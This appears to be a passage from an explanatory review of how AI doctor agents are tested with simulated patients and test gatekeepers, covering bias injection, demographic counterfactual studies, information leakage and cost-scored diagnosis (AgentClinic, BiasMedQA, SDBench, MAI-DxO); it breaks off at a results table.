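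Invented facts are harder to spot. Suppose the doctor agent asks the man with the embolism whether he has been on a long flight, which raises the risk of a clot. His file doesn't mention travel. The patient agent can say it doesn't know, which would sound odd from a real patient, or it can make up an answer. A made-up answer points towards the right diagnosis if it is yes and away from it if it is no. The answer may also change between runs, so two doctor agents that ask the same question can receive different evidence.

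A language model can subtly distort the patient it plays. In *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (2025), experienced clinicians conducted 20 interviews with virtual patients and tended to rate the patients' symptoms as somewhat more severe than the profiles specified. Emotion is another weakness. *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different* (2026) cites repeated findings of an "empathy gap", in which the conversation is fluent but feels unlike one with a real patient. This gap matters a great deal when the task is to break bad news, though it may matter little when the task is to identify an embolism.

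### Ratings, fact checks and comparisons with actors

A single realism score can't show which of these faults a patient agent has, so newer evaluations rate different aspects of realism separately. For *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that explain discharge instructions, two emergency physicians talked to 48 virtual patients and rated whether each one matched its assigned personality, education, health literacy and memory, and whether its account made medical sense. Raters using the form in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), which covers simulated mental-health patients, also judge whether the patient volunteers an unrealistically complete picture, the kind of excessive disclosure that Du and colleagues found.

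A fact check compares each answer with the case file. In tests of *DxDirector*, a diagnostic system, GPT-4o looked up facts in the case record on request, and an audit found that 99.45% of its answers were accurate. If errors are independent, a ten-turn episode has about a 95% chance (0.9945¹⁰) of containing none, and an episode that uses all 20 turns AgentClinic allows has about a 90% chance (0.9945²⁰). Patient agents may well make more errors, because GPT-4o was playing a physician who reads out findings, which is easier than playing a patient.

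Fact checks can miss two problems. A patient agent that volunteers everything in its file passes every check, because all its statements are true. When the file has no answer, as with the flight, the checker has nothing to compare the reply with.

A checker also has to work out which agent invented a fact. Liu and colleagues counted 728 hallucinations (unsupported statements) by one agent system on the exam-derived cases. Some were patient statements made up by the doctor agent, which had asked a question and then assumed the answer in its later reasoning. A reader who saw only the final explanation could easily blame the patient agent.

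*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares virtual patients with transcripts of people playing patients, because privacy rules make real consultations hard to obtain. It acknowledges that these transcripts are an imperfect standard. Actors learn to portray a case consistently and reveal information on cue, so a model could closely resemble an actor and still be more orderly than most real patients.

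### EvoPatient and later simulators

Du and colleagues built EvoPatient to stop patient agents from giving away too much information. It is intended for training human doctors, but patient agents in a benchmark need the same restraint. The system learns through practice consultations without changing the underlying model.

1. A doctor agent questions a patient agent that has a real medical record. Half of the questions in a ten-turn session are cheat questions.
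2. For each question, another agent picks out the rules of patient behaviour that apply. The patient agent answers with those rules in its prompt.
3. If the answer passes a quality check, the system stores it in a library with the question, the relevant part of the record and the selected rules.
4. When a new question arrives, the system finds the most similar stored questions and adds their answers and rules to the patient agent's prompt as examples.

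The doctor agents also improve. The system stores good sequences of questions and uses them to suggest what to ask next, and a doctor agent can consult agents from other specialties. Better questions give the patient agent more useful practice.

After EvoPatient's patient agent had practiced on 200 cases, Du and colleagues tested it on about 3,000 questions from 150 cases. They scored its answers from 0 to 1 on faithfulness to the record and the role, and on robustness, which meant not revealing information that a doctor should have to draw out by questioning. The agent scored 0.88 for faithfulness and 0.94 for robustness. The same kind of model with two fixed examples in its prompt scored 0.74 and 0.82.

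Human experts also compared the two versions' answers. On cheat questions, they preferred EvoPatient 51% of the time and the version with fixed examples 10% of the time, and called the rest draws. On ordinary questions, they called 64% of the comparisons draws. The main gain was therefore in resisting cheat questions, which Du and colleagues had set out to improve.

Their third measure, relevance, is less convincing. It scores how close the answer is in meaning to the question, so a patient agent could raise its score by repeating the question, which the AgentClinic raters disliked. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their agents sometimes still fail on cheat questions and can behave like "answering machines". The study evaluated the quality of questions and answers but did not measure diagnostic accuracy, so it remains unclear how much a doctor agent's score would fall with a more guarded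 patient.

Later simulators vary the patient's character more deliberately. *EmoPatient* (2026), designed for palliative care conversations, makes the patient's changing emotions central. AgentClinic can add biases to the patient's prompt, and *GPAgentBench-2K* includes patients who are disoriented or give vague and incomplete answers. Two senior physicians audited 32 of its consultations and found that the patient agents kept to their difficult roles and rarely contradicted the records. That sample is large enough to reveal common faults but could easily miss rare ones.

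Difficult patients make the test more realistic, but they make a failure harder to interpret. If a vague patient never mentions when his cough began, the doctor agent may have asked badly, or the patient agent may have been going to withhold the date however the question was phrased. Asking the same patient agent the question in several clear ways would show whether the doctor agent could have obtained the answer.

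## Giving simulated patients and doctors biases

Designers can also make a consultation harder by giving the patient or the doctor a bias. A cognitive bias is a systematic error in reasoning. For example, a doctor with recency bias who has just diagnosed cancer may suspect it in the next patient too. A patient who has read about cancer online may keep believing they have it, whatever the doctor finds. An implicit bias is an unconscious association about a social group that affects how someone treats its members, such as distrust based on race, gender or education.

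### How a prompt injects a bias

AgentClinic includes 23 biases of both kinds. Schmidgall and colleagues add them through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. For self-diagnosis bias, they tell the patient agent that it has researched its symptoms online and remains convinced it has cancer, even if the doctor disagrees. For confirmation bias, they tell the doctor agent that it is initially confident the patient has cancer.

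These instructions are crude. Every cognitive bias prompt mentions cancer, whatever the patient's illness, so a doctor agent can often dismiss the suggestion easily. The racial bias prompt mentions only "a particular race", so it cannot reproduce a prejudice against any actual group. It also makes the bias explicit by instructing the agent to distrust the other person.

Researchers use the word "bias" for three different tests, which are easy to confuse.

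| Test | What the researcher changes | What a change in the results means |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor agent told to act biased | The doctor agent's instructions | The model plays the part, and doing so causes errors |
| A doctor agent with a biased patient | The patient agent's instructions | The patient misleads the doctor agent or withholds information |
| A doctor agent with no instruction about bias | A demographic detail of the patient | The model's own decisions depend on who the patient is |

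Researchers must change a demographic detail to show that a model treats patients unequally without being told to. If they instruct the model to distrust women, its distrust shows only that it follows the instruction.

### Misleading hints in exam questions

Some of the same researchers had already tried a simpler test, BiasMedQA. In *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) added a misleading sentence to 1,273 licensing-exam questions. In one version, they told the model that most of its colleagues believed a particular wrong answer. This lowered GPT-4's accuracy more than any other hint did, by about 10 percentage points from 72.7%. GPT-3.5 fell from 49.7% to 23.9%. Telling GPT-4 that it was initially confident in a wrong answer had almost no effect.

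A short warning could restore much of the lost accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy had fallen to 62.7% when it was told that doctors most often make a certain wrong diagnosis, and a reminder about this bias raised it back to 72.0%. The weaker models improved much less.

In BiasMedQA the hint always points to a wrong answer, so a model that ignored every hint would do best. In a hospital, the opinion of most colleagues is evidence, and a good doctor gives it some weight. Mixing in correct hints would show whether a model can tell good advice from bad.

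### What happened in AgentClinic

AgentClinic lets bias emerge over a whole conversation. Schmidgall and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B as doctors and averaged the results within each kind of bias.

| Injected bias | GPT-4 accuracy | Mixtral-8x7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 37% |
| Patient, cognitive | 48% | 35% |
| Doctor, cognitive | 50.3% | 29% |
| Patient, implicit | 51.3% | 32.7% (average for patient and doctor) |
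| Doctor, implicit | 50.5% | 32.7% (average for patient and doctor) |

The paper gives a margin of plus or minus 3.3 points for GPT-4's unbiased accuracy. This is about one standard error, so the 95% interval is roughly twice as wide. Most of GPT-4's drops are smaller than 3.3 points, and the largest, at 4 points, is still within the 95% interval.

By a rough calculation, chance could produce a gap of 7 to 9 points between one unbiased run of 215 cases and the average of several biased runs. GPT-4's results are therefore consistent with either no effect or a real loss of several points. Mixtral's 8-point drop with a cognitively biased doctor is borderline.

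The transcripts make it more believable that bias affected Mixtral. When given a recency bias, its doctor agent fixated on the recent diagnosis and ignored symptoms the patient mentioned later. GPT-4 tended to look for more information when new findings did not fit its first idea.

GPT-4 lost less accuracy in AgentClinic than in BiasMedQA. This could mean bias affects it less in a conversation, but the hints also differed. BiasMedQA suggested a wrong answer to each question, while AgentClinic suggested cancer in every case.

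### When the model refuses the part

A small drop in accuracy can also mean that the model never acted on the bias. In 25 of the 215 dialogues with gender bias, GPT-4 openly declined to adopt the bias. Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 may be a poor model for simulating human bias, and warn that its refusals do not rule out biases of its own.

Open refusals at this rate would hide only a little of the effect. If a bias lowered accuracy by 8 points whenever the model followed the instruction, refusals in 25 of 215 dialogues would reduce the average drop to 8 × 190/215, or about 7 points. Noncompliance could explain drops as small as GPT-4's only if the model also silently ignored the instruction in many other dialogues. A disclaimer also doesn't guarantee unbiased behaviour. Mixtral sometimes promised to provide the best care it could, but its accuracy fell further than GPT-4's.

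Researchers can address this by checking each transcript for the intended behaviour before interpreting the score. For example, the physicians who audited *GPAgentBench-2K* judged whether its patients kept to their roles. These roles include distrustful and overanxious patients, and "pleasing" ones who play down their symptoms. A model may accept these roles more readily, because a patient can distrust doctors without being prejudiced against a social group.

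### Ratings from simulated patients

After each consultation in AgentClinic, the patient agent rates from 1 to 10 its confidence in the doctor's assessment, how likely it is to follow the treatment (compliance), and how likely it is to consult the same doctor again. A self-diagnosis bias lowered confidence by 4.7 points, willingness to return by 2 and compliance by 1. Other cognitive biases had little effect. The implicit biases lowered all three ratings, and distrust of the doctor's education had the most consistent effect.

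These ratings are weak evidence about real patients because the instruction that creates the bias also shapes the rating. One patient agent, told that its doctor went to a low-ranked medical school, rated its willingness to return at 2 and cited the school as its reason. Another, told to distrust the doctor's gender, chose 6 even though it considered the doctor thorough and the diagnosis accurate. Schmidgall and colleagues caution that the ratings may not reflect how real patients would feel.

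The ratings are more useful for checking whether GPT-4, which played the patients, refused to act biased. If it had ignored the instructions completely, the ratings would hardly have fallen. To learn whether the doctor agent also behaved worse, researchers could have a separate rater with no bias instruction score the same transcripts.

### Changing one detail

A counterfactual pair is a stronger test of the model's own behaviour. The researcher runs the same case twice, changing only a demographic detail, and compares the decisions. For example, *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) changed only the patient's pronouns and found some cases in which GPT-4.1's reasoning shifted.

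Suppose a doctor agent sees 200 patients with chest pain, each presented once as a man and once as a woman, and can order a CT scan.

| | CT for the woman | No CT for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| **CT for the man** | 120 | 26 |
| **No CT for the man** | 10 | 44 |

The agent scans 146 of the men (73%) and 130 of the women (65%). If these were two separate groups of 200 people, the 95% margin on the 8-point difference would be about 9 points, so chance could explain it. But these are the same cases. In 164 of them the agent made the same decision for both patients, and only the other 36 can show a preference. The margin for paired cases is

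1.96 × √[26 + 10 − (26 − 10)²/200] / 200 ≈ 0.058

or about 6 points, so the difference is now larger than chance would usually produce. If the patient's sex made no difference, the 36 changed decisions should divide about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 26 to 10 would happen only about 1% of the time.

Some of the 36 changed decisions, 18% of the 200 cases, may not be due to bias, because language models often give different answers to the same input. To check, the researcher should also run the men's cases twice without changing anything. If the decision changes in 32 of those 200 cases, 36 changes are hardly more than the agent's usual inconsistency would produce. The uneven split is still evidence of bias, since random inconsistency should not favour either sex.

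*Instability Floors* (2026) uses the term "instability floor" for the rate at which an agent disagrees with itself. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) found that one agent changed its action in 8.7% of repeated pairs. The rate was 2.2% for moving patients to intensive care and 17.9% for caution with controlled substances, which include opioids. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

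Many reported effects of demographics fall in the same range. Young and Matthews cite work by Purkayastha and colleagues in which adding a demographic description changed 20.3% of six models' answers to exam questions. They also cite a study of emergency triage in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. Without a floor for the same model and task, it is hard to tell how many of these changes were caused by demographics.

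### What the paired studies found

The largest of these studies, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), looked at emergency care. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 500 vignettes and presented each one once without a demographic label and once with each of 23 labels for race, gender identity, income, housing and sexual orientation. Nine other models decided how urgent the case was, which tests to run, whether to admit the patient, and whether to recommend a mental health assessment.

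The largest differences were in recommendations for mental health assessments. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend one for an unhoused patient than for the same patient without a label, and 40.6% more likely for a transgender man. Differences in urgency were much smaller. When Omar and colleagues combined all the models, Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender patients scored only 0.015 to 0.018 higher than the control on a scale from 0 to 1. High-income patients were more likely to get advanced tests, and low-income patients less likely.

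Some of these differences may be medically justified. A doctor might reasonably admit an unhoused patient who has nowhere safe to recover, but extra scans for a rich patient with the same symptoms are harder to defend. The control is also imperfect, because adding any label changes the text as well as the patient's identity. Comparing one label with another, such as high income with low income, would avoid that problem.

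A larger version of the study later appeared in *Nature Medicine*. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, it used 1,000 cases with 32 variations each, and the patterns remained after correction for the number of comparisons. This correction matters because about 15 of 1,386 comparisons would look as strong as the CT example by chance, even if there were no real effects.

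Young and Matthews made exactly that many comparisons in a study of pain treatment, and none was statistically significant after correction. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models on six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians, varying the patient's race and sex. Some versions stated race and sex directly, while others suggested them only through the patient's name. Each comparison used the same case and the same random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices as far as possible.

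Differences in the models' ratings of pain severity were all equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids is less reassuring because in an earlier part of the study, with four models and six cases, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's race or sex, with the same White male reference patients receiving the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

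The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Omar and colleagues found their largest effects for housing, gender identity and sexual orientation in mental health decisions, and Young and Matthews tested none of these. Results for sex and pain also vary between studies. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which tested three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication. A model that passes a test for racial bias in pain treatment may still be biased against other groups in other decisions.

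### Pairs in an interactive environment

All of these comparisons use cases with fixed information. Mount Sinai said in 2025 that Omar's team planned to simulate conversations with several steps next. Changing only one detail is much harder in a conversation. A patient agent told it is a woman may describe the same chest pain differently from one told it is a man. If the doctor agent then orders fewer scans for the woman, the patient agent's description may have caused the difference.

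FairMedAgent, the evaluation program behind *Instability Floors*, tests agents over several steps while controlling for this. It keeps the clinical content fixed and returns the same tool results whatever the patient's demographics, so the description of the patient is the only planned difference. An environment like AgentClinic could do something similar by giving the patient agent a neutral file and showing the demographic detail only to the doctor agent. Scripted answers would give more control, but the patient could no longer respond freely.

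Human actors cannot provide such closely matched pairs, because changing the patient's race or sex usually means changing the actor. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) could not meaningfully analyze these effects because its actors covered a limited demographic range.

Paired episodes could also reveal unequal treatment that a diagnostic score misses. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2026) proposes comparing the trajectories of matched patients who receive the same final diagnosis. A doctor agent might correctly diagnose an embolism in both the man and the woman, but ask the woman six more questions before ordering her CT scan.

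## Controlling what the environment reveals

The number of questions a doctor agent needs to ask before it orders a CT scan depends partly on how much the environment reveals in each answer. For example, a man with a dry cough might be taking lisinopril, which can cause it. If he mentions the drug in his first reply, the case tests whether the agent recognizes the cause, as a written vignette would. Having him mention it only when asked about his medicines tests whether the agent asks the right questions.

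Zhang tested two models on the same 80 cases, both with the whole case in the prompt and in an interactive version where the model had to gather the facts itself. Qwen-Turbo's average diagnosis score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 with the whole case and 0.28 in the interactive version. Kimi-K2.5's score dropped only from 0.58 to 0.51, so the gap between the models doubled. By another measure, however, Kimi-K2.5 did better in the interactive version, where 26% of its diagnoses were exactly correct, compared with 13% when it had the whole case. Zhang treats the whole comparison as descriptive.

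### The rules of release

A simulation can protect the diagnosis by withholding it from the component that talks to the doctor agent. Chen and colleagues split the patient in two. An "observable" patient answers the doctor agent's questions and has only the information a patient could report. A "latent" patient holds the full record, including the diagnosis, and passes facts only to authorised components such as the laboratory physician. The doctor agent cannot use a leading question to extract a diagnosis that the observable patient never received, though the underlying model may still infer it from the symptoms.

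Other rules limit how much a single request can release. The simulated patient in *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) must answer only the question asked. In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026), each reply draws on at most two facts from the file, and a separate reporter returns test results without rewording them. The simulator in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) releases at most one test report per turn and none on the first. These caps stop an agent from collecting the whole history with one broad question, but they also make any limit on turns more restrictive.

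Designers must also decide how precisely the agent has to name a test. *CLINENV* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to match orders to results, so abbreviations work and an order for a blood count returns the whole panel. Zhang's MedEvoEval accepts only exact names from its catalogue, though it ignores differences in capitalization and stray spaces.

Strict matching can hide evidence from an agent that requests the right information in the wrong format. To measure this effect, Zhang added a program that corrected formatting errors, action names and unambiguous test names without changing the medical content. The share of Qwen3.5's episodes with an error fell from 86% to 5%, and the model ordered almost twice as many tests. Its overall score rose from 0.34 to 0.46, so the original score had partly reflected its formatting as well as its medical ability. The other three models'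 results hardly changed.

### SDBench's Gatekeeper

In SDBench, a single model (OpenAI's o4-mini) answers for the patient, the examination room and the laboratory. Nori and colleagues call it the Gatekeeper and give it the complete journal case, including the final diagnosis. Physicians devised its rules:

- It releases only what a clinician could legitimately learn from the question or test.
- It refuses vague orders. "CBC" (a complete blood count) is specific enough, but "blood work" is not.
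- It withholds imaging until the agent orders it.
- It releases a pathognomonic finding, one that establishes a disease by itself, only when the agent orders the exact confirmatory test.
- It gives no diagnostic impressions, interpretations or hints.

Suppose a patient has enlarged lymph nodes in the chest and a biopsy that shows lymphoma. If an agent orders a chest CT, the environment should report the enlarged nodes without revealing the biopsy result or calling the nodes suspicious for lymphoma.

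Giving the Gatekeeper the diagnosis helps it identify and withhold decisive findings, and invent missing results that fit the disease. The drawback is that only its instructions prevent it from revealing the diagnosis to the doctor agent.

Nori and colleagues had a panel of physicians review 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, some taken from the case and some invented. The physicians looked for diagnostic clues, results of tests nobody had ordered, interpretation, and decisive findings released too early. They flagged eight replies as potentially problematic but, after discussion, judged that none had leaked the diagnosis.

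This is reassuring, but small error rates add up over an episode. Zero leaks in 508 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6% (3/508, the usual 95% limit when no events are observed). Physicians who attempted SDBench cases made about 14 requests per case. If each request gets one reply and errors are independent, up to 8% of episodes that long could contain a leak. About one in five would contain a reply that a physician might flag, at the observed rate of eight such replies in 508.

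A reviewer reading single replies could also miss a slight but systematic bias, such as invented blood results that tend to suggest the right disease. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, tested for this with emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV. They trained a statistical model on real laboratory results to predict which of 50 diagnosis groups a patient belonged to. They had simulators invent results for 460 patients, with and without the final diagnosis in the simulator's input. If the diagnosis leaked, the true group would be easier to predict from the results invented with it. Across five simulators, including the diagnosis made a difference of at most 1.4 percentage points.

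The test was limited to laboratory results and to gatekeepers that followed SDBench-style instructions but ran on smaller open-weight models. Invented scan and biopsy reports are written in free text, which leaves more room for a clue. Even the simulators that did not receive the diagnosis had a history written after doctors knew it. A simple text classifier could identify the diagnosis group from that history 56% of the time, so withholding the diagnosis removed little information.

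### When the case has no result

In the pilot studies for SDBench, a significant fraction of requests were for details missing from the published case. Every environment needs a policy for handling such requests, and any policy can mislead.

In AgentClinic, the file for the man with the embolism has an ECG, a blood test and a CT scan, but no ultrasound of the legs. A doctor agent that suspects a clot might reasonably order one before the CT, because clots in the lung often come from the leg veins and ultrasound involves no radiation. Nobody knows what the ultrasound would have shown, because only some patients with an embolism have a visible clot in the leg.

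| Policy | Reply to the order | How it could mislead the agent | How it could distort the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not available" | No result | The test seems off the intended path, so the agent may stop considering a clot | An agent can gain by reading gaps in the file as clues |
| Default normal | No clot in either leg | The agent counts a made-up negative against embolism | A sensible order leads to a wrong diagnosis |
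| Invented but consistent | A clot, or clear veins, as the model chooses | A clot all but gives away the diagnosis, and clear veins argue against it | Two agents that place the same order may get different evidence |
| Closed catalogue | An invalid request, which the environment logs | The agent may infer that the test is irrelevant | The agent loses points for a reasonable order |

SDBench at first answered "Not Available" when an agent requested information missing from the case. Nori and colleagues dropped this reply because it showed which requests were outside the expected path and discouraged valid alternative reasoning. The audiology simulator gives a stronger hint. If a test is missing, the patient replies that the nurse said it wasn't needed for their condition, which sounds like medical advice from someone who knows the case. In *MedEasy* (2026), a study of simulated patients for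 training, human learners who could not find an expected test or treatment could take its absence to mean that it was unnecessary or that the case's author had not intended that route.

Leaving gaps in the record unfilled can also distort a measure of wasted orders. ClinEnv returns nothing for a laboratory test that the hospital did not record, and counts the order as wasted. Between 60% and 73% of the laboratory orders from Llama and Gemma models had no result, compared with 11% to 19% for three GPT models. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of poor test selection. A difference that large probably does partly reflect judgement, but a missing result shows only that the hospital did not run the test, which might still have been useful.

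Returning a normal result for any undocumented finding lets the consultation continue, and the result will often be right because case reports tend to omit normal findings. But the errors can be dangerous. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) studied programs that calculate a patient's risk category from a clinical note. When the calculation treated undocumented findings as normal, it put about one patient in twelve into too low a category, even with clean notes and a simulated clinician who made no mistakes. On real case reports, it gave the right category only two-thirds of the time. An environment with this policy would give a doctor agent the same falsely reassuring results, then penalize it for relying on them. *KlinikeBench* uses fixed values for missing vital signs and default entries for some histories, medications and allergies.

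Invented results avoid the obvious signal of a gap, and SDBench gives no indication that they are invented. The most obvious danger is that they reveal too much, but Zhu and colleagues mostly found the opposite for laboratory tests. They measured how much diagnostic information survives in simulated results:

Signal retention = (p_sim − 0.02) / (p_real − 0.02)

Here p_real is the average probability that the statistical model assigns to the true diagnosis group when given real results, p_sim is the same for simulated results, and 0.02 is the probability expected by chance with 50 groups. With invented values of 0.22 for p_real and 0.10 for p_sim, retention would be 0.08/0.20, or 40%. The prompted gatekeepers retained 16% to 62% of the real signal, while simulators trained on hospital records retained 70% to 84%.

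A doctor agent that orders a useful but undocumented blood test may therefore learn less than it would in a hospital. The effect on final scores is less clear. In an exploratory analysis, Zhu and colleagues found signs that gatekeepers' results can still raise the scores of agents that rely on laboratory tests. One possible reason is that a language model can interpret another model's tidy results more easily than real ones.

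Designers can at least make invented results consistent between agents by writing them in advance. KlinikeBench stores 132 responses, each for a particular study in a particular case, so every agent that orders that study in that case gets the same reply. Two of the responses say that the study is "not indicated", which gives the agent the clue that SDBench tried to remove. For some other orders, KlinikeBench returns a result marked as mocked. Labelling an invented result is more honest than leaving it unlabelled, but it also reveals that the case file contains no result for that study.

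### The closed catalogue

MedEvoEval shows the doctor agent a list of permitted tests and uses ordinary code to look up each order. An order over the test limit returns "budget_limited", a name outside the catalogue returns "not_allowed", and a permitted test with no result for this patient returns "not_in_case". Any other order returns the stored result text. Because the lookup is ordinary code, it adds no invented findings, and the same sequence of orders returns the same responses on every run.

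The test catalogue can itself give the agent clues about the case. In the synthetic sample case that Zhang provides, the catalogue contains only an electrocardiogram and troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, and the patient has results for both. An agent given a catalogue this short would know which tests matter before it asked anything. A long catalogue shared by all cases reveals less but leaves more tests without results.

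Invalid orders also reduce the score. MedEvoEval's utility is

U = 0.6S − 0.2(T/10) − 0.1(E/3) − 0.1R

where S is the quality of the final answer, T the number of turns, E the number of tests ordered and R the share of those tests that returned nothing. Suppose an agent orders the CT for the man with the embolism and also tries the leg ultrasound. The ultrasound costs 0.02 for the turn, 0.033 for the test and 0.05 because half of its orders are now invalid, a total of about 0.10. Improving the diagnosis by one grade on Zhang's five-level scale adds only 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.075. One reasonable order that the file cannot answer therefore costs more than a grade of diagnostic accuracy.

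Kimi-K2.5 had the highest average share of invalid tests, at 19%, compared with 1% for Qwen3.5. But Kimi ordered nearly three times as many tests and gave much better final answers. The log records badly named tests separately from tests the case lacks, but R combines them. Penalising only badly named tests would be fairer to agents that investigate more widely.

### Asking for evidence with the diagnosis in hand

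When an environment withholds findings, an agent can do poorly because it asks bad questions or because it reasons badly about the answers. Wang and colleagues designed DiagTrace to test the questioning separately. The doctor agent under test receives the final diagnosis at the start, then has 15 turns to recover the findings and events documented in a published case report.

A report agent answers each request with at most one documented event. If several match, it gives the earliest one it has not yet released, and if none match, it returns "unavailable". It must not interpret findings or treat a gap in the report as a negative result. If the report never mentions temperature, an agent that asks about fever therefore does not learn whether the patient had one.

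Wang and colleagues compared four models on 225 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 67% of the available events, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 66% each, and GPT-4.1 mini 58%. The environment returned "unavailable" for 25% to 35% of their requests. The models stopped after 10 to 12 turns on average, so the 15-turn limit explains only part of what they missed.

When a report contained pathology, such as a biopsy, the models requested it in 74% to 86% of cases, but they requested a documented physical examination in only 25% to 42%. This may partly reflect the task, since an agent that already has the diagnosis has an incentive to go straight to the evidence that confirms it.

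On 16 of the cases, Wang and colleagues also ran a fixed checklist. It made the same requests for every patient, starting with the history, examination and blood tests, regardless of the diagnosis or the replies. With the same number of turns as each model, it recovered 45% to 54% of the events. Kimi beat it by 21 percentage points and Gemini by 16. Claude's lead of 10 points and GPT-4.1 mini's lead of 2 could have been due to chance. A high recovery rate is therefore weak evidence of skilful questioning unless it clearly exceeds that of a routine checklist.

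The results show that knowing the diagnosis isn't enough to make these models gather the documented evidence thoroughly. But the events include treatments and outcomes that come after the diagnosis, so missing a third of them doesn't mean missing a third of what a doctor would need. DiagTrace's measure of overlap with the report also penalises an extra category of request twice as heavily as a missed one. A category is extra if it doesn't appear in the report, so a good question that the report's author never addressed counts against the agent.

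### Clues outside the answers

A doctor agent can also learn about the correct decisions from the interface. At each stage of a hospital admission, ClinEnv offers only the submission tools that match the decisions in the record, and tells the agent how many decisions of each type to submit. Lu and colleagues do this so that scores reflect clinical decisions rather than guesses about format. But an agent told to submit one procedure learns that the patient had one, and whether to do a procedure at all is often a large part of the decision.

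Records made around the time of a decision can reveal it too. ClinEnv searches up to ten events on either side of each decision and removes entries for the same drug or procedure from the evidence. Clues still remain in the paper's own example. The first decision for a patient with anaemia is an endoscopy to look for bleeding in the gut, but the record available beforehand includes an order for a bowel-cleansing drink. The third decision is to start tramadol for rib pain, but tramadol already appears in the nurse's medication records at the first stage.

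The opening description may leak the most information about the diagnosis. Benchmark builders often have a language model write it from a discharge summary, whose author already knew the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues compared such descriptions with information from the triage desk and the patient's earlier medical history. Four language models named the right diagnosis group for 25.4% of patients when given the triage version, 39.7% when given the benchmark-style summary, and 45.3% when given the full history from the discharge summary.

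These summaries had already passed a filter that rejected any text stating the diagnosis. Deleting all remaining diagnosis terms from every version lowered accuracy but left the gap at about 15 points. Much of the information was in ordinary clinical words, such as "melena" (black stools that point to bleeding in the gut). Some patients probably did report these symptoms on arrival, but MIMIC-IV has no bedside notes from that time to confirm it. Zhu and colleagues therefore call the gap an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The summaries also raised the scores of six interactive agents but barely changed their ranking, so this kind of leak affects claims about an agent's accuracy more than claims about which agent is better.

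## Diagnosis with a price on every test

An agent that orders every available test will eventually find most diseases, so a benchmark that scores only the diagnosis rewards indiscriminate testing. SDBench, which Microsoft AI introduced in 2025, therefore reports two results for each agent: the share of its 304 CPC cases it diagnosed correctly and the average cost of the work-up. Nori and colleagues don't combine these into one score. Gorry did in 1967, so he had to decide how many tests would count as much as one misdiagnosis.

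### How the bill adds up

At each turn, the doctor agent can ask questions about the history or examination, order tests by name, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the episode. A judge model accepts the diagnosis if it would lead to much the same management as the published diagnosis.

Each visit costs $300, and an unbroken run of questions counts as one visit. Ordering a test ends the visit, so the next question starts a new one. To price a test, a language model translates the order into one or more standard billing codes used by US hospitals. A program then looks up each code in the 2023 price list of one large US health system. This works for over 98% of orders, and a language model estimates a price for the rest.

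In this example the test prices are invented:

| Step | Charge |
|---|---|
| Ask four questions | $300 |
| Order a blood count ($50) and a chest X-ray ($150) | $200 |
| Ask two more questions | $300 |
| Order a chest CT | $1,000 |
| Give the diagnosis | $0 |
| **Total** | **$1,800** |

If the agent had asked all six questions at the start, it would have paid $1,500. It could also have asked thirty questions in the first visit for the same $300. The rule makes one long interview cheaper than several short visits. This pricing suits a clinic, where the patient has to come back, better than a hospital ward, where the doctor can walk back to the bed.

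### One model playing five doctors

Nori and colleagues also built a diagnostic system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). An orchestrator is a program that takes a language model through a fixed routine of prompts. In this one, a single model plays a panel of five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
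- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best distinguish between those diseases.
- Dr. Challenger looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to help.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

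The panel debates, then asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives a diagnosis. An optional budget tracker estimates the bill so far and the price of each proposed test, and the panel can then cancel an order. Unlike Gorry's program, the panel has no table of probabilities to calculate from, so the model estimates them itself.

In one published transcript, the panel used this routine on the case of a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. It first asked 15 questions, all within one $300 visit. It suspected IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that causes scar-like tissue to build up, and ordered a cheap blood test to check. The result was normal, so the panel moved Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare blood-cell disorder, to the top of its list and ordered a biopsy of the tissue around a kidney.

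Nori and colleagues ran the system in five ways. "Instant Answer" gives a diagnosis from the opening summary alone, and "Question Only" allows questions but no tests, so it always costs $300. The budgeted version uses the tracker and a spending limit, while the unconstrained version has neither. The ensemble runs several unconstrained panels on the same case, and another panel picks the best of their diagnoses. The ensemble's cost includes every test any panel ordered, with duplicates counted once.

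### What accuracy cost in 2025

The main results used OpenAI's o3, a model that newer ones have since replaced, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest.

| | Correct diagnoses | Mean cost per case | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 | 56 |
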